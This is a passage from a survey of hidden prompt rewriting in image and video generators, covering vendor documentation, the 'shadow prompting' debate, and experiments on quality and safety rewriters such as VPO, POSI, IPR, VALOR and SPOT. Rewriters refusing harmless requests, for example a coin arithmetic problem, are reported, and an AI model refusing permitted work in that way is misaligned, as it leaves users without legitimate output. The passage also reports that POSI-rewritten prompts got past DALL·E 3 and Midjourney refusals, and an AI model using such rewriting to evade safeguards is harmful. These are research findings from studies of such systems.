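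In more than three quarters of the tests, the system neither refused nor produced anything forbidden. Rewriting might explain some of these safe pictures, but so might the image model's training or test prompts that failed to elicit the intended harm. OpenAI doesn't separate these explanations. The system nearly always blocked prompts in the sexual content category, while in most other categories it usually returned a safe picture, so an average over all categories is of little use for judging how requests are handled.

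The 1.09% is lower than the 1.64% for ChatGPT Images 2.0, but OpenAI notes that the difference is not statistically significant. It also warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that ordinary users send such prompts at a different rate. Every prompt in the test was meant to produce a forbidden picture, so the results do not estimate over-refusal. They also do not measure fidelity.

### Switches, returned prompts and error messages

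Google Cloud treats the rewriter mainly as a way to improve quality. Imagen customers can turn it off by setting `enhancePrompt` to false. Google Cloud recommended doing so for one fast version of Imagen 4, which could give undesirable results when the rewriter expanded a complex prompt. The company's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes a similar switch for Veo, its video generator.

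Microsoft took the opposite approach with DALL·E 3 on Azure, where customers could neither disable nor customize rewriting. It called rewriting "essential for responsible and high-quality generations". The difference probably reflects what each company wanted from the rewriter. If customers can turn rewriting off, the developer can't rely on it to remove harmful content, and the filters have to handle original prompts. Microsoft's rewriter included safety guidance, so turning it off would have removed a safeguard.

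The table compares the systems on four questions. "Not stated" means the documents named in this section don't settle the question. For Imagen and Veo, those documents are Google Cloud's pages about the rewriter.

| System | Can the user switch rewriting off? | Is the rewritten prompt shown? | Which text do the filters check? | Does an error name the text that caused the block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
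| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT (2023) | Not stated | Not stated | Messages between the user and ChatGPT; not stated for word lists | Not stated |
| DALL·E 3 on Azure (retired) | No | Yes, to the developer | "The prompt", in a step listed after revision | Not stated; the response gives a category and severity |
| OpenAI's current image tool, called by a chat model | Not stated | Yes, to the developer | All prompts; original or rewritten not stated | No; it can give the stage and a broad category |
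| OpenAI's current image models, called directly | Not stated | No | All prompts; whether any rewriting takes place is not stated | No; it can give the stage and a broad category |
| Google's Imagen | Yes | Only if the original is under 30 words | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google's Veo | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

It is unclear whether prompts are rewritten when developers call OpenAI's image models directly. According to OpenAI's reference page, these models don't return a revised prompt. The page mentions a `prompt_rewriter` setting only in a list of features that don't work with one file format, and doesn't explain what it does. Microsoft's documentation offers a partial clue, since it rules out prompt transformation for any Azure model that doesn't return a revised prompt. If OpenAI's newer models also return no revised prompt on Azure, then their prompts aren't rewritten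 there.

Developers who describe their safety checks often use the word "prompt" without specifying whether they mean the user's original text or the rewritten version. For Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI removed in 2026, OpenAI listed "output scene description texts" among the things its classifiers checked. These could be rewritten prompts, or captions that another model wrote for the finished video. NVIDIA's page on its Cosmos guardrails is clearer because it names both the original and the rewritten prompt.

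Error messages seldom show whether a request was blocked because of the user's own words or because of the rewriting. The "input" stage in OpenAI's current errors covers the prompt and any other inputs, so if rewriting added a suspicious word to a harmless prompt, the user would get the same label as someone who had typed the word. OpenAI advises developers to keep the message to users generic in most cases and to use the details for logs and support. In the two user reports of blocked DALL·E 3 requests about Isis and Athena, the error messages did point to the rewritten text, so providing this information is technically possible.

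### The dispute over hidden rewriting

Salvaggio (2023) argued in *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* that hidden rewriting gives companies editorial control over what people create. He compared it to shadow banning, in which a social media platform lets someone post but hides the post from others. With "shadow prompting", users can type a forbidden request, but their words never reach the generator, and they may not find out.

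Salvaggio objected to the vagueness of the rules as well as to the secrecy. DALL·E 3's reported instructions forbade "any imagery that would be offensive", and he asked who decides what is offensive, and to whom. He also worried that rewriting would hide a generator's biases from researchers. If the rewriter adds "woman" to some prompts for a doctor, researchers can no longer tell from the pictures what the generator would draw by default. In earlier research, he had found that DALL·E 2 would show men kissing but not women kissing, and he used this to draw conclusions about the training data and OpenAI's filters. That method depends on knowing which prompt produced the picture.

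Salvaggio proposed that companies disclose when they use such practices, use them sparingly and give independent researchers access to data. He took these proposals from a report on shadow banning by Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation. Salvaggio accepted that rewriting is often harmless or even useful, and that secrecy makes a system harder to exploit because people who don't know their prompt has changed can't easily adjust it. But he complained that secrecy also obstructs researchers, who often have to probe a closed system from outside.

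The main argument for rewriting prompts is that the service might otherwise refuse them. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* describes a system that could alter a prompt when a violation seemed unintentional and block the blatant cases. Someone who mentions a brand in passing would probably prefer a picture with a generic object to an error message. The argument is much weaker when the forbidden element is the point of the request. A cartoonist who asks for a named politician and gets an anonymous man in a suit has in effect been refused, but has to work that out from the picture. Avoiding a refusal also doesn't require hiding the change, because a service could rewrite the prompt and tell the user what it changed.

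Some interfaces return the rewritten text, which answers part of the complaint. Besides OpenAI's image tool and the retired Azure service, Venice includes the final prompt in its response whenever it has applied a rewrite. If the rewriting fails or is skipped, Venice uses the original prompt and omits that part of the response, so a developer can tell which text the generator received. But the text goes to an application's developer, and users see it only if the developer displays it. It also comes without an explanation, so a user who compared the two versions could see that a name had disappeared, but not whether the rewriter had followed a safety rule or paraphrased badly.

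When a system returns the rewritten prompt, researchers can measure how much it differs from the request, although they still can't see the filter's result for each version. They can't make this comparison for the longest prompts on Google Cloud, because of its 30-word limit, or for any prompts that developers send directly to OpenAI's current image models.

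## Experiments on output quality with and without rewriting

To measure what a rewriter contributes, researchers have to run the same generator with and without it. Developers' documents contain few such comparisons, but research papers report several, with results that seem to conflict. When people tried to copy a picture, rewriting cancelled more than half of DALL·E 3's advantage over a weaker generator. When researchers gave short prompts to a video generator, rewriting raised one score from about 46 to 72 out of 100. Much of the difference probably comes from how much the user had decided before the rewriting.

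### Copying a picture with DALL·E 3

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment, for which they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In December 2023 they showed each participant one of 15 target images from marketing, graphic design and architectural photography, and asked for as close a copy as possible. Participants had 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts. Everyone who finished received $4, and the best fifth received another $8. The final sample was 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

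The researchers randomly gave each person one of three systems:

- DALL·E 2, an older generator that used the prompt as typed.
- DALL·E 3 "verbatim", where a hidden message told GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged.
- DALL·E 3 "revised", where GPT-4 rewrote the prompt as it did by default.

Participants did not know which system they had, or that anything might change their words.

To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and compared each with the target. They used CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures and texts into vectors, and averaged the results:

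$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{t}}{\lVert \mathbf{g}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{t} \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th image and $\mathbf{t}$ is the vector for the target. As in the similarity check for prompts, a value closer to 1 means a closer match. Averaging over ten images reduces the effect of any one image that matches well by chance.

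People with the verbatim version of DALL·E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL·E 2. People with the revised version scored only 0.0069 higher. The share of the gain that rewriting erased is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.0069}{0.0164} \approx 0.58$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The gain itself was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations, so rewriting cost users roughly 0.11 standard deviations. That is a large part of a small improvement. It does not mean that the pictures were 58% worse.

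The verbatim arm also involved some rewriting, because OpenAI offered no way to switch the rewriter off at the time. GPT-4 changed 59% of the prompts in that arm despite the hidden message. Jahani and colleagues measured the changes with a text-matching score on which 100 means identical, and the average was 77 in the verbatim arm and 44 in the revised arm. The experiment therefore compares light rewriting with heavy rewriting. If light rewriting also did some damage, a comparison with unchanged prompts would have shown a larger loss.

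The researchers found that GPT-4's revised prompts often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. Rewriting may also have made it harder for people to learn how their wording affects the picture, because someone who changes a word can't be sure that the word, and not the hidden rewriter, changed the result. Participants who used DALL·E 3 without rewriting wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of the DALL·E 2 group, and the gap grew as they went on. The researchers then ran the DALL·E 2 group's prompts on DALL·E 3. The better generator alone raised the score by 0.0084, about half of the total gain, and the rest came from people adapting their prompts to it.

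Jahani and colleagues did not rerun the revised group's prompts without rewriting, so their data don't show how much rewriting harmed each prompt and how much it harmed users' learning. The difference matters for service design because showing users the rewritten prompt would help them learn how their wording affects the picture, but it wouldn't remove an unwanted detail from the first one.

### Short prompts for video

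VPO, the video prompt rewriter built by Cheng and colleagues, typically receives short requests such as "A person is cheerleading" from users who have no particular cheerleader in mind. Developers of video generators commonly give such requests to a general language model along with a few examples of good prompts. Cheng and colleagues instead trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, specifically to rewrite them.

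The training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4o wrote detailed versions of about 10,000 real user prompts, including around 1,000 on unsafe subjects. It then checked that each version was harmless, matched the user's request except where safety required a change, and contained enough detail to help the generator. GPT-4o corrected the versions that failed, and Llama learned to produce the final texts.

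In the second stage, the trained rewriter wrote four candidates for each of another 10,000 or so prompts, and two kinds of feedback turned these into pairs of better and worse versions:

- For text feedback, GPT-4o compared each candidate with the original prompt. If it found a fault, it wrote a corrected version, which became the better half of a pair.
- For video feedback, the generator made a video from each candidate that had passed the text check. A scoring model called VisionReward rated the videos, and two candidates became a pair if their scores differed by more than 0.5.

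The rewriter then learned from the pairs by direct preference optimization, which minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(p^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(p^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(p^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(p^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the better and worse rewrites, $\pi$ is the rewriter in training, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from the end of the first stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the rewriter's probability of producing $p^{+}$, relative to the frozen copy's, rises more than its probability of producing $p^{-}$. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the rewriter close to that copy.

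Cheng and colleagues tested the result on CogVideoX-5B, a video generator, with VBench, a standard set of video prompts and scores. Some of the scores, in per cent:

| Prompts | Several objects | Human action | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.67 | 88.00 | 41.32 |
| Promptist | 18.34 | 77.40 | 24.93 |
| Developer's own rewriting, with GLM-4 | 72.38 | 98.40 | 55.60 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 72.21 | 99.20 | 53.13 |
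| VPO | 75.73 | 99.60 | 55.68 |

For scenes with several objects, VPO gained about 30 points over the original prompts. The developer's ordinary rewriting gained almost nine tenths as much, so most of the benefit came from giving the generator any detailed prompt. This fits the Princeton experiment, in which generators trained on long captions did poorly with short prompts. Human judges who compared pairs of videos also preferred VPO to the original prompts and, by a smaller margin, to the developer's rewriting. *The Devil Is in the Prompts* (Gao et al., 2025) also reports better videos from a different rewriter, which adds modifiers to the user's prompt and matches its format to the generator's training prompts.

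Promptist, a rewriter made for image generators, lowered all the scores in the table on CogVideoX-5B, so a longer or more elaborate prompt isn't enough. Cheng and colleagues don't investigate why the scores fell. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes a newer image generator, offers a plausible reason: each generator learns under its own conditions and so needs its own rewriter. Similar generators may still be able to share one. Cheng and colleagues also tested VPO on another video generator, Open-Sora 1.2, using a version trained with the smaller CogVideoX-2B. The score for several objects rose from 55.99 with the original prompts to 67.88 with VPO, compared with 65.02 with GPT-4o.

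### Why rewriting helps some users and hurts others

If a user just wants a picture of a cheerleader, the rewriter can choose the uniform's color and the setting without harming the result, and the generator gets the kind of text it was trained on. But one participant in the DALL·E 3 experiment had to reproduce a picture of a particular woman with black gloves, a mask and a red shopping basket. If the target has a plain background and the rewriter adds a crowded supermarket, the copy gets worse.

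Added detail doesn't always make the output worse, even for a user with an exact target. Without it, the generator would use its default, which could be just as wrong, as with the surgeon's ethnicity. Rewriting does harm when the added detail is further from the target than the default would have been, when the extra text makes the generator follow the user's own words less closely, or when the rewriter changes something the user specified. All three become more likely as the user's prompt becomes more complete, because fewer useful additions remain and the rewriter has more of the user's details to get wrong.

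*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a method for training image generators. When a generator fails to follow a prompt, a language model identifies the mistake (such as two apples instead of three) and writes an improved prompt, which also rewords the whole scene. The method treats the new prompt's effect as the sum of a useful correction and "rewrite drift", so that the generator can learn mainly from the correction.

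Developers can limit drift through the instructions they give the rewriter. *PromptSMC* (2026) includes several such instructions, from an "extensive" one that asks for more detail and description to a "constrained" one that allows changes only to wording and photographic presentation. The constrained rewriter may not add objects or attributes, or change counts, colours or positions. This instruction would suit a user who has a specific result in mind, though it would presumably lose some of the improvement that rewriting brought to short video prompts.

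The service would still have to know which kind of user it has. A short prompt doesn't always mean the user has no preference, as with the surgeon who was supposed to be sitting at a desk. One solution is to ask the user. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a system that asks questions and builds the prompt from the answers, so the added details are the user's own.

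### People and language models as prompt writers

*AtelierEval* (2026) is a useful test of this explanation because it includes both vague and exact requests. It compares prompts written by eight language models with prompts written by 48 people, half novices and half skilled users. Its 360 tasks are split equally between open-ended requests, lists of exact requirements, and pictures to imitate. The writers have one attempt and don't see any results before submitting. Four image generators then produce four images from each prompt, and only the best one counts. A judge based on the language model GPT-5.4 checks this image against a list of yes-or-no requirements. The judge was right in 93.4% of its image checks on a sample that experts had labelled.

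For the tasks with exact requirements, the researchers also gave two of the generators, GPT-Image-1 and Flux Pro, the task description without rewriting it. GPT-Image-1, from OpenAI, has an internal rewriter, but Flux Pro doesn't. The table shows the share of requirements that the images met and the share that the prompts stated explicitly. The row for language models is the average of the three strongest models when given a simple instruction.

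| Source of the prompt | Met by GPT-Image-1 | Met by Flux Pro | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description, unchanged | 69.6% | 32.2% | Not scored |
| Language models | 47.1% | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| Novices | 62.8% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| Skilled users | 81.5% | 72.4% | 78.1% |

On GPT-Image-1, having a language model write the prompt reduced the share of requirements met by more than 20 percentage points. Even novices did better than the models. A more elaborate instruction asking the models to reason in a structured way made almost no difference on this generator.

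The researchers attribute the drop to a conflict between the language model's reasoning and GPT-Image-1's internal rewriting. At least part of the drop may have a simpler explanation. The last column shows that the models' prompts stated only about a third of the requirements, and a generator can satisfy a missing requirement only by luck. Omission can't fully explain the results, since the same prompts did slightly better than the full description on Flux Pro. Perhaps Flux Pro handled the full list so badly that a clearer scene outweighed the lost information. The researchers couldn't switch off GPT-Image-1's internal rewriter, so the result shows the effect of adding a second rewriter.

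The imitation tasks resemble the DALL·E 3 experiment, but here the language models did well. On GPT-Image-1, images from the three strongest models' prompts met 69.2% of the requirements, compared with 43.8% for novices. With the more elaborate instruction, the models reached 76.1%, compared with 70.4% for the skilled users. Unlike GPT-4 in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, these models could see the target. GPT-4 had only the participant's description and had to guess the rest. A language model can therefore describe a target well and still be a poor rewriter for someone who wants to copy it, if it lacks the information that the user has.

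*AtelierEval* also found signs that built-in rewriting makes results more alike. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average picture quality for the eight language models ranged only from 4.12 to 4.22 on GPT-Image-1, but from 3.68 to 3.98 on Flux Pro. The two generators differ in other ways, so GPT-Image-1's internal rewriter may not be the only cause. Skill still mattered on GPT-Image-1, where novices averaged 3.25 and skilled users averaged 4.01.

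### Newer generators

The rewriter has taken on a larger job in some of the systems released since then. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, tested image and video generators on pictures of a card with a question and an empty answer box. The questions ranged from copying a string of characters to arithmetic and general knowledge. The text instruction was always the same and simply asked the generator to complete the task on the card. In a second condition, a rewriter saw the card as well and produced a detailed prompt. The researchers then deleted the answer from that prompt and left the rest as it was. Some of the results, as the percentage of correct answers:

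| Generator | No rewriter | Rewriter | Rewriter, answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (image) | 0.0 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| FLUX.3-klein (image) | 0.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| LongCat-Image-Edit (image) | 0.0 | 20.4 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-H3 (video) | 1.4 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| Wan2.2 (video) | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The third column shows that the answer in the rewritten prompts made the difference. Without it, the prompts were still long and detailed, but the generators failed again. The rewriter had solved the problem, and the generator only had to draw the solution. Some generators, including LongCat-Image-Edit and Wan2.2, couldn't do even that reliably.

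This is an extreme case of a request that leaves out what the generator needs. The original prompt contains nothing about the answer, so the rewriter has to supply all of it and can spoil almost nothing. The case also matters for choosing which text to filter, because when the original prompt is a general instruction, the rewritten prompt gives a filter much more information about what the generator will draw.

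The pattern seems to hold for newer generators, with larger effects at one end. Rewriting helps when it supplies missing information and hurts when it replaces or drops information already there. The evidence is weakest for the systems that most people use. GPT-Image-2.5, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Nano-Banana-2.1 answered 92% to 98% of the questions correctly, but Chu and colleagues couldn't turn off the rewriting or reasoning step in these closed systems, so their results without it are unknown. The cards are also an unusual task, and success on them doesn't show how a rewriter treats a carefully written description of an ordinary picture.

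### What automatic scores miss

The studies define quality differently. Jahani and colleagues compared every image with a known target, so an unwanted supermarket in the image could lower the score. VBench's multiple-objects test only checks whether a video contains the objects in the prompt, so a video can still get full marks if the rewriter adds a dog to a request for a chair and a table.

Some fidelity checks have the same blind spot by design. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) counts changes to a prompt's style, objects, attributes, numbers and relations only when the rewrite removes or contradicts something the user stated. Adding a compatible style or visual detail doesn't count as style drift. This rule is sensible for a user who typed "a person hugging", but compatible additions could be exactly what went wrong for the participants who had to copy a picture,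 and the rule wouldn't count them.

*AtelierEval* cites research in which general scores like CLIP agreed poorly with human perception, particularly on spatial arrangement and logical consistency. Because of this weakness, Jahani and colleagues repeated their analysis with DreamSim, a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity more closely. The two measures correlated at 0.76 and gave the same main findings, so the 58% loss is unlikely to be an artifact of CLIP alone. Still, neither measure can replace asking the participants which picture they preferred.

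Two reasonable measures of quality can also give different results for the same change. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) compares two ways of rewriting prompts for Qwen-Image, with a language model either writing ordinary prose or filling in a fixed structure. The structured prompts gave better alignment and won more direct comparisons, but they scored lower on DPG-Bench, a standard test of how well images follow detailed prompts.

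Using the same model to train and evaluate a rewriter is another problem. GPT-4o wrote and corrected VPO's training examples, and Cheng and colleagues also used it to judge whether the rewritten prompts were accurate and harmless. VPO may partly have learned GPT-4o's preferences. VisionReward, which supplied the video feedback, comes from the same research project as MonetBench, one of the two general video tests in the study. The VBench scores and human comparisons are therefore better evidence for VPO than the MonetBench scores.

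These quality scores describe only requests that resulted in a picture. In the DALL·E 3 experiment, some prompts set off OpenAI's safety system when the researchers ran them again to get more images. They resubmitted such prompts up to 50 times and removed 305 that still didn't yield enough images. Some of these prompts had worked for the participants, but OpenAI had since changed its filters. The exclusions are few and probably didn't affect the main result. In general, though, if rewriting made a filter refuse more harmless prompts, an average over the pictures produced wouldn't show it.

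### Whether enhancement makes prompts more harmful

Cheng and colleagues also examined safety. They gave 500 varied user prompts to each rewriter and had GPT-4o classify the rewritten versions. The versions of VPO in this table learned from videos by CogVideoX-5B, except for the one with only the first stage, which had no video feedback:

| Rewriter | Aligned with the principles | Unsafe | Imprecise | Refused |
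|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 with examples | 83.4% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.4% | 2.4% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| VPO, first stage only | 93.8% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| VPO, without text feedback | 92.8% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| VPO, complete | 94.8% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 0.0% |

The ordinary rewriters produced an unsafe prompt in 27 and 12 of the 500 cases, compared with two for the complete VPO. They also sometimes refused harmless requests, including a subtraction problem about coins. The versions of VPO differed from each other by only a few prompts. Still, the version without text feedback was worse than the first stage alone, and the gap was wider for the smaller CogVideoX-2B, at 2.0% against 0.8%. Optimising for attractive videos may therefore undo some of the safety a rewriter has already learned.

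In a separate test, people rated videos made from 200 prompts from a safety benchmark on a scale from completely safe to extremely unsafe. VPO produced a clearly higher share of completely safe videos than the ordinary rewriters. The version without text feedback again did worse than the first stage alone.

These comparisons are between rewriters, and the table has no row for the original prompts, so it can't show whether ordinary enhancement raised or lowered the rate of unsafe content. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues give, rewriting added graphic detail in one case and removed it in another. GLM-4 described the injuries in more detail when rewriting a prompt about a hospital with badly injured patients. For a prompt about a fatal accident in the subway, GLM-4 kept the blood on the tracks, while GPT-4o left it out.

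*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares rewritten prompts with their originals. The researchers suspected that image generators with a built-in language model might make unsafe prompts worse by elaborating on them. They had three such models, Bagel, Janus and Janus Pro, rephrase a set of unsafe prompts and measured the toxicity of the text. Average toxicity fell for all three, so rephrasing seems to soften the wording even when its purpose isn't safety. But some prompts may still have become more toxic, and a toxicity score may drop because the words are more polite, even if the scene they describe is unchanged. It remains open whether enhancement alone leads to fewer harmful pictures or videos than the original prompts.

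VPO's better safety record also has a drawback that its scores don't measure. Its version of the hospital prompt shows caring professionals in a calm, sterile ward. The accuracy principle makes an exception for safety, so a rewrite can count as aligned even if it replaces the main subject of the request. The developer wants this if the user was after gore, but the teacher who wanted a First World War field hospital would lose the scene. The 94.8% in the table could include such cases.

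## Experiments on rewriters built to remove harmful content

Safety was one of several aims for VPO. Other rewriters were built mainly to turn harmful prompts into harmless ones, including POSI (2024), Iterative Prompt Refinement (2025), VALOR (2025) and SPOT (2026). In their developers' main tests, all four cut the share of harmful pictures by about half or more. The evidence that they preserve the rest of the request is weaker, and some of the published instructions require the rewriter to change more than the harmful part.

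Most of the tests used versions of Stable Diffusion, a several-year-old family of openly available image generators. The percentages are more useful for comparing rewriters than for predicting how often a current commercial service would produce something harmful.

### Pairs of toxic and clean prompts

*Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) built POSI from I2P, a collection of about 4,700 real prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The researchers gave 3,561 of these to GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a few handwritten examples, and asked it to change only the words that would have a harmful effect. GPT-3.5 refused some, which left 3,390 pairs of a toxic prompt and its clean version. The researchers then trained a smaller language model, LLaMA 7B, to produce the clean version from the toxic one.

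In the next stage, the rewriter practised on another 842 prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew ten pictures from each rewritten prompt, and the rewriter learned to increase this reward, averaged over the pictures:

$$R = 5\,(1 - q) + \min(0.31,\; a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(r(x)\mid x)}{\pi_0(r(x)\mid x)}$$

Here $q$ is the Q16 image filter's probability that the picture is inappropriate, and $a$ is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the rewritten prompt $r(x)$. As in VPO's training, the last term keeps the rewriter $\pi$ close to $\pi_0$, its state after the first stage.

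The reward puts much more weight on safety than on fidelity, since the safety term can reach 5 and the similarity term only 0.31. The similarity term also compares the picture with the rewritten prompt instead of the original. If the rewriter turned a battlefield into a flower garden and the generator drew a good garden, $a$ would be high. Wu and colleagues chose this comparison because it kept training stable, and they argue that early in training the rewritten prompt is still close to the original. The last term also helps fidelity, since GPT-3.5 had instructions to leave harmless words alone. But no part of the reward directly measures whether the user's subject is still in the picture.

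Wu and colleagues tested POSI on 300 other I2P prompts, 50 from each of six categories, and on 30 prompts written from templates that often produce harmful pictures. They counted a picture as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet, a nudity detector, flagged it. They set NudeNet to flag bare armpits and bellies, so the count probably includes some harmless pictures of athletes and swimmers.

POSI reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 49% to 24% on I2P and from 72% to 26% on the templates. After the first training stage alone, the share was still 38% on I2P, so learning from pictures produced more than half of the improvement there. The baselines intervene in the generator. With a negative prompt, which lists things to avoid, the share was 27%. With the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the generator away from harmful concepts, it was 18%. Adding POSI lowered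 these figures to 13% and 11%, so a rewriter can be useful even when the generator has its own safeguards.

Wu and colleagues measured fidelity by using BLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare the pictures with the original prompts. Adding POSI to the methods that steer the generator lowered the score by 12% on average. The researchers also collected 20 prompts that both DALL·E 3 and Midjourney had refused. After POSI rewrote them, DALL·E 3 accepted 18 and Midjourney accepted 19.

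### Showing the rewriter the picture

POSI was trained using pictures, but in use it rewrites prompts without checking the pictures they produce. It therefore relies on safe-looking prompts giving safe pictures, even with generators that weren't part of its training. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* describes IPR, a system that avoids this assumption by checking each picture. The generator first makes a picture from the original prompt. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, then evaluates the prompt and picture together and either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt. The generator makes a new picture from each new prompt, and the process repeats up to a fixed number of rounds.

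Training followed POSI's two stages, with GPT-4.1 supplying the examples of when to keep a picture and how to change a prompt. The reward is different:

$$R(x, i') - R(x, i) + \alpha k, \qquad R(x, i) = 1 - q(i) + \beta\, a(x, i)$$

The rewriter receives picture $i$ and either keeps it ($k = 1$) or changes the prompt ($k = 0$), and $i'$ is the resulting picture. If it keeps the picture, $i' = i$ and the reward is $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 0.3. The rewriter should therefore change the prompt only when the expected improvement is more than 0.3. The similarity $a$ compares the picture with the original prompt $x$, which corrects a weakness in POSI's reward.

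The researchers used the same 300 prompts as Wu and colleagues. "Kept" in this table is the share of runs in which the rewriter accepted a picture within the permitted rounds:

| Rewriter | Inappropriate pictures | Match with the original prompt (BLIP) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | Not in this comparison | Does not apply |
| POSI | 24% | 0.230 | Does not apply |
| IPR 3B, one round | 18% | 0.233 | 7.9% |
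| IPR 3B, three rounds | 13% | 0.212 | 14.8% |
| IPR 7B, one round | 19% | 0.245 | 36.8% |
| IPR 7B, three rounds | 16% | 0.239 | 89.0% |

After one round, the small model produced fewer inappropriate pictures than POSI, and its pictures matched the prompts about as well. After two more rounds, its pictures were safer but matched the prompts less well than POSI's. The larger model's pictures after three rounds were slightly less safe than the small model's but matched the prompts considerably better.

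In principle, IPR changes a prompt only when the picture is unsafe, but the small model rewrote prompts more often than that. The detectors found nothing wrong with 51% of the pictures from the original prompts, yet the model left only 7.9% of the prompts unchanged. It must have rewritten at least 43% of the prompts after seeing a picture that the detectors would have passed. Some of those pictures may have been harmful in ways the detectors missed, but the larger model left more than four times as many prompts unchanged, with almost the same safety result.

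The low figure after three rounds also shows that most of the small model's final pictures were never checked. In 85% of runs, the model reached the limit without accepting any picture, and the system returned the last one, which the model had not examined. With the larger model, 89% of final pictures were checked.

The balance also depends heavily on $\alpha$. When the researchers raised it from 0.3 to 0.5, the small model kept more pictures, which meant fewer unnecessary changes, but the share of inappropriate pictures after three rounds rose from 13% to 29%.

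### Identifying the kind of risk first

VALOR, the conditional rewriter by Zhao and colleagues, tries to avoid unnecessary changes by examining the prompt before anything else happens. It looks for four kinds of trouble:

- Blocked words, using a word list.
- Unsafe meaning, using a similarity check against a set of known unsafe phrases.
- A sensitive place combined with an unsuitable act, such as pole dancing in a parliament. The prompt's vector has to be close to both.
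- A harmful thing that the prompt forbids or negates. Given "naked running is forbidden", a generator may well draw the running, because it has no good way to draw the prohibition. VALOR finds such cases by analysing the grammar of the sentence.

The result determines which of three sets of instructions the language model receives. One covers sexual, violent and similar content, another covers breaches of social norms, and the third covers ambiguous intentions. Once the rewritten prompt passes the second text check, the generator makes a picture from it and a classifier checks the picture. If the picture fails, VALOR adds a phrase such as "in artistic illustration style" to the prompt and generates a new picture. This may well make the picture safer, but a user who asked for a photograph gets an illustration.

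For one test, Zhao and colleagues wrote 412 prompts about behaviour in places such as memorials, temples and schools. About 60% of the prompts were violations. With DeepSeek 7B as the rewriter and Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the generator, VALOR wrongly flagged 6.5% of the acceptable prompts and missed 11.2% of the violations. The missed prompts would have gone to the generator unchanged, as with any conditional rewriter. When the researchers removed the detectors and had the system rewrite every prompt, it missed no violations but also rewrote all the acceptable prompts.

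In the same test, at least 84.9% of each generator's pictures passed the image safety checks without VALOR, even though most of the prompts were violations. Either many of the prompts produced harmless pictures, or the checks missed breaches of social norms. The second explanation is plausible, because a nudity detector would not flag a picture of a party at a memorial.

Zhao and colleagues also compared VALOR with methods that change the generator. On the sexual prompts in I2P, the share of safe pictures rose from 67.9% with the unmodified generator to 92.7% with VALOR. RECE, which erases concepts from the generator, reached 92.9%, but its pictures matched the prompts much less closely, with a CLIP score of 21.05 against VALOR's 27.69. On prompts from the website 4chan, VALOR raised the share of safe pictures from 83.2% to 99.6%. On ordinary photo captions, VALOR and the unmodified generator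 had the same CLIP score.

VALOR's score of 27.69 on the sexual prompts is a little suspicious, since the unmodified generator scored only 26.70. A system that removes part of what users ask for should normally match their prompts less well. The score would make more sense if it was computed against the rewritten prompts, but then it would not measure fidelity to the original ones.

### Replacing only the risky words

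Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, wanted to make the smallest change that brings a prompt below a chosen level of risk. A language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lists the risky phrases in the prompt together with replacements, and so proposes up to 16 new versions at a time. The same model estimates the risk of each version from its text. SPOT then selects the version $x'$ with the lowest value of

$$J(x') = d(x, x') + 20 \max\left(0,\; \hat{u}(x') - 0.05\right)$$

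where $d$ is the angle between the sentence vectors of the original and the new version, in radians, and $\hat{u}$ is the estimated risk between 0 and 1. The original is always among the candidates, so a prompt with an estimated risk of 0.05 or less stays as it is.

After up to three such searches, the generator draws the selected version. Another model, SafeQwen2.5-VL-7B, scores the picture, and SPOT accepts it if the score is no higher than 0.05. Otherwise the procedure starts again. SPOT needed 1.78 attempts on average. For 3.6% of prompts it ran out of attempts and returned the last picture even though it had failed the check. A service could easily refuse these prompts instead.

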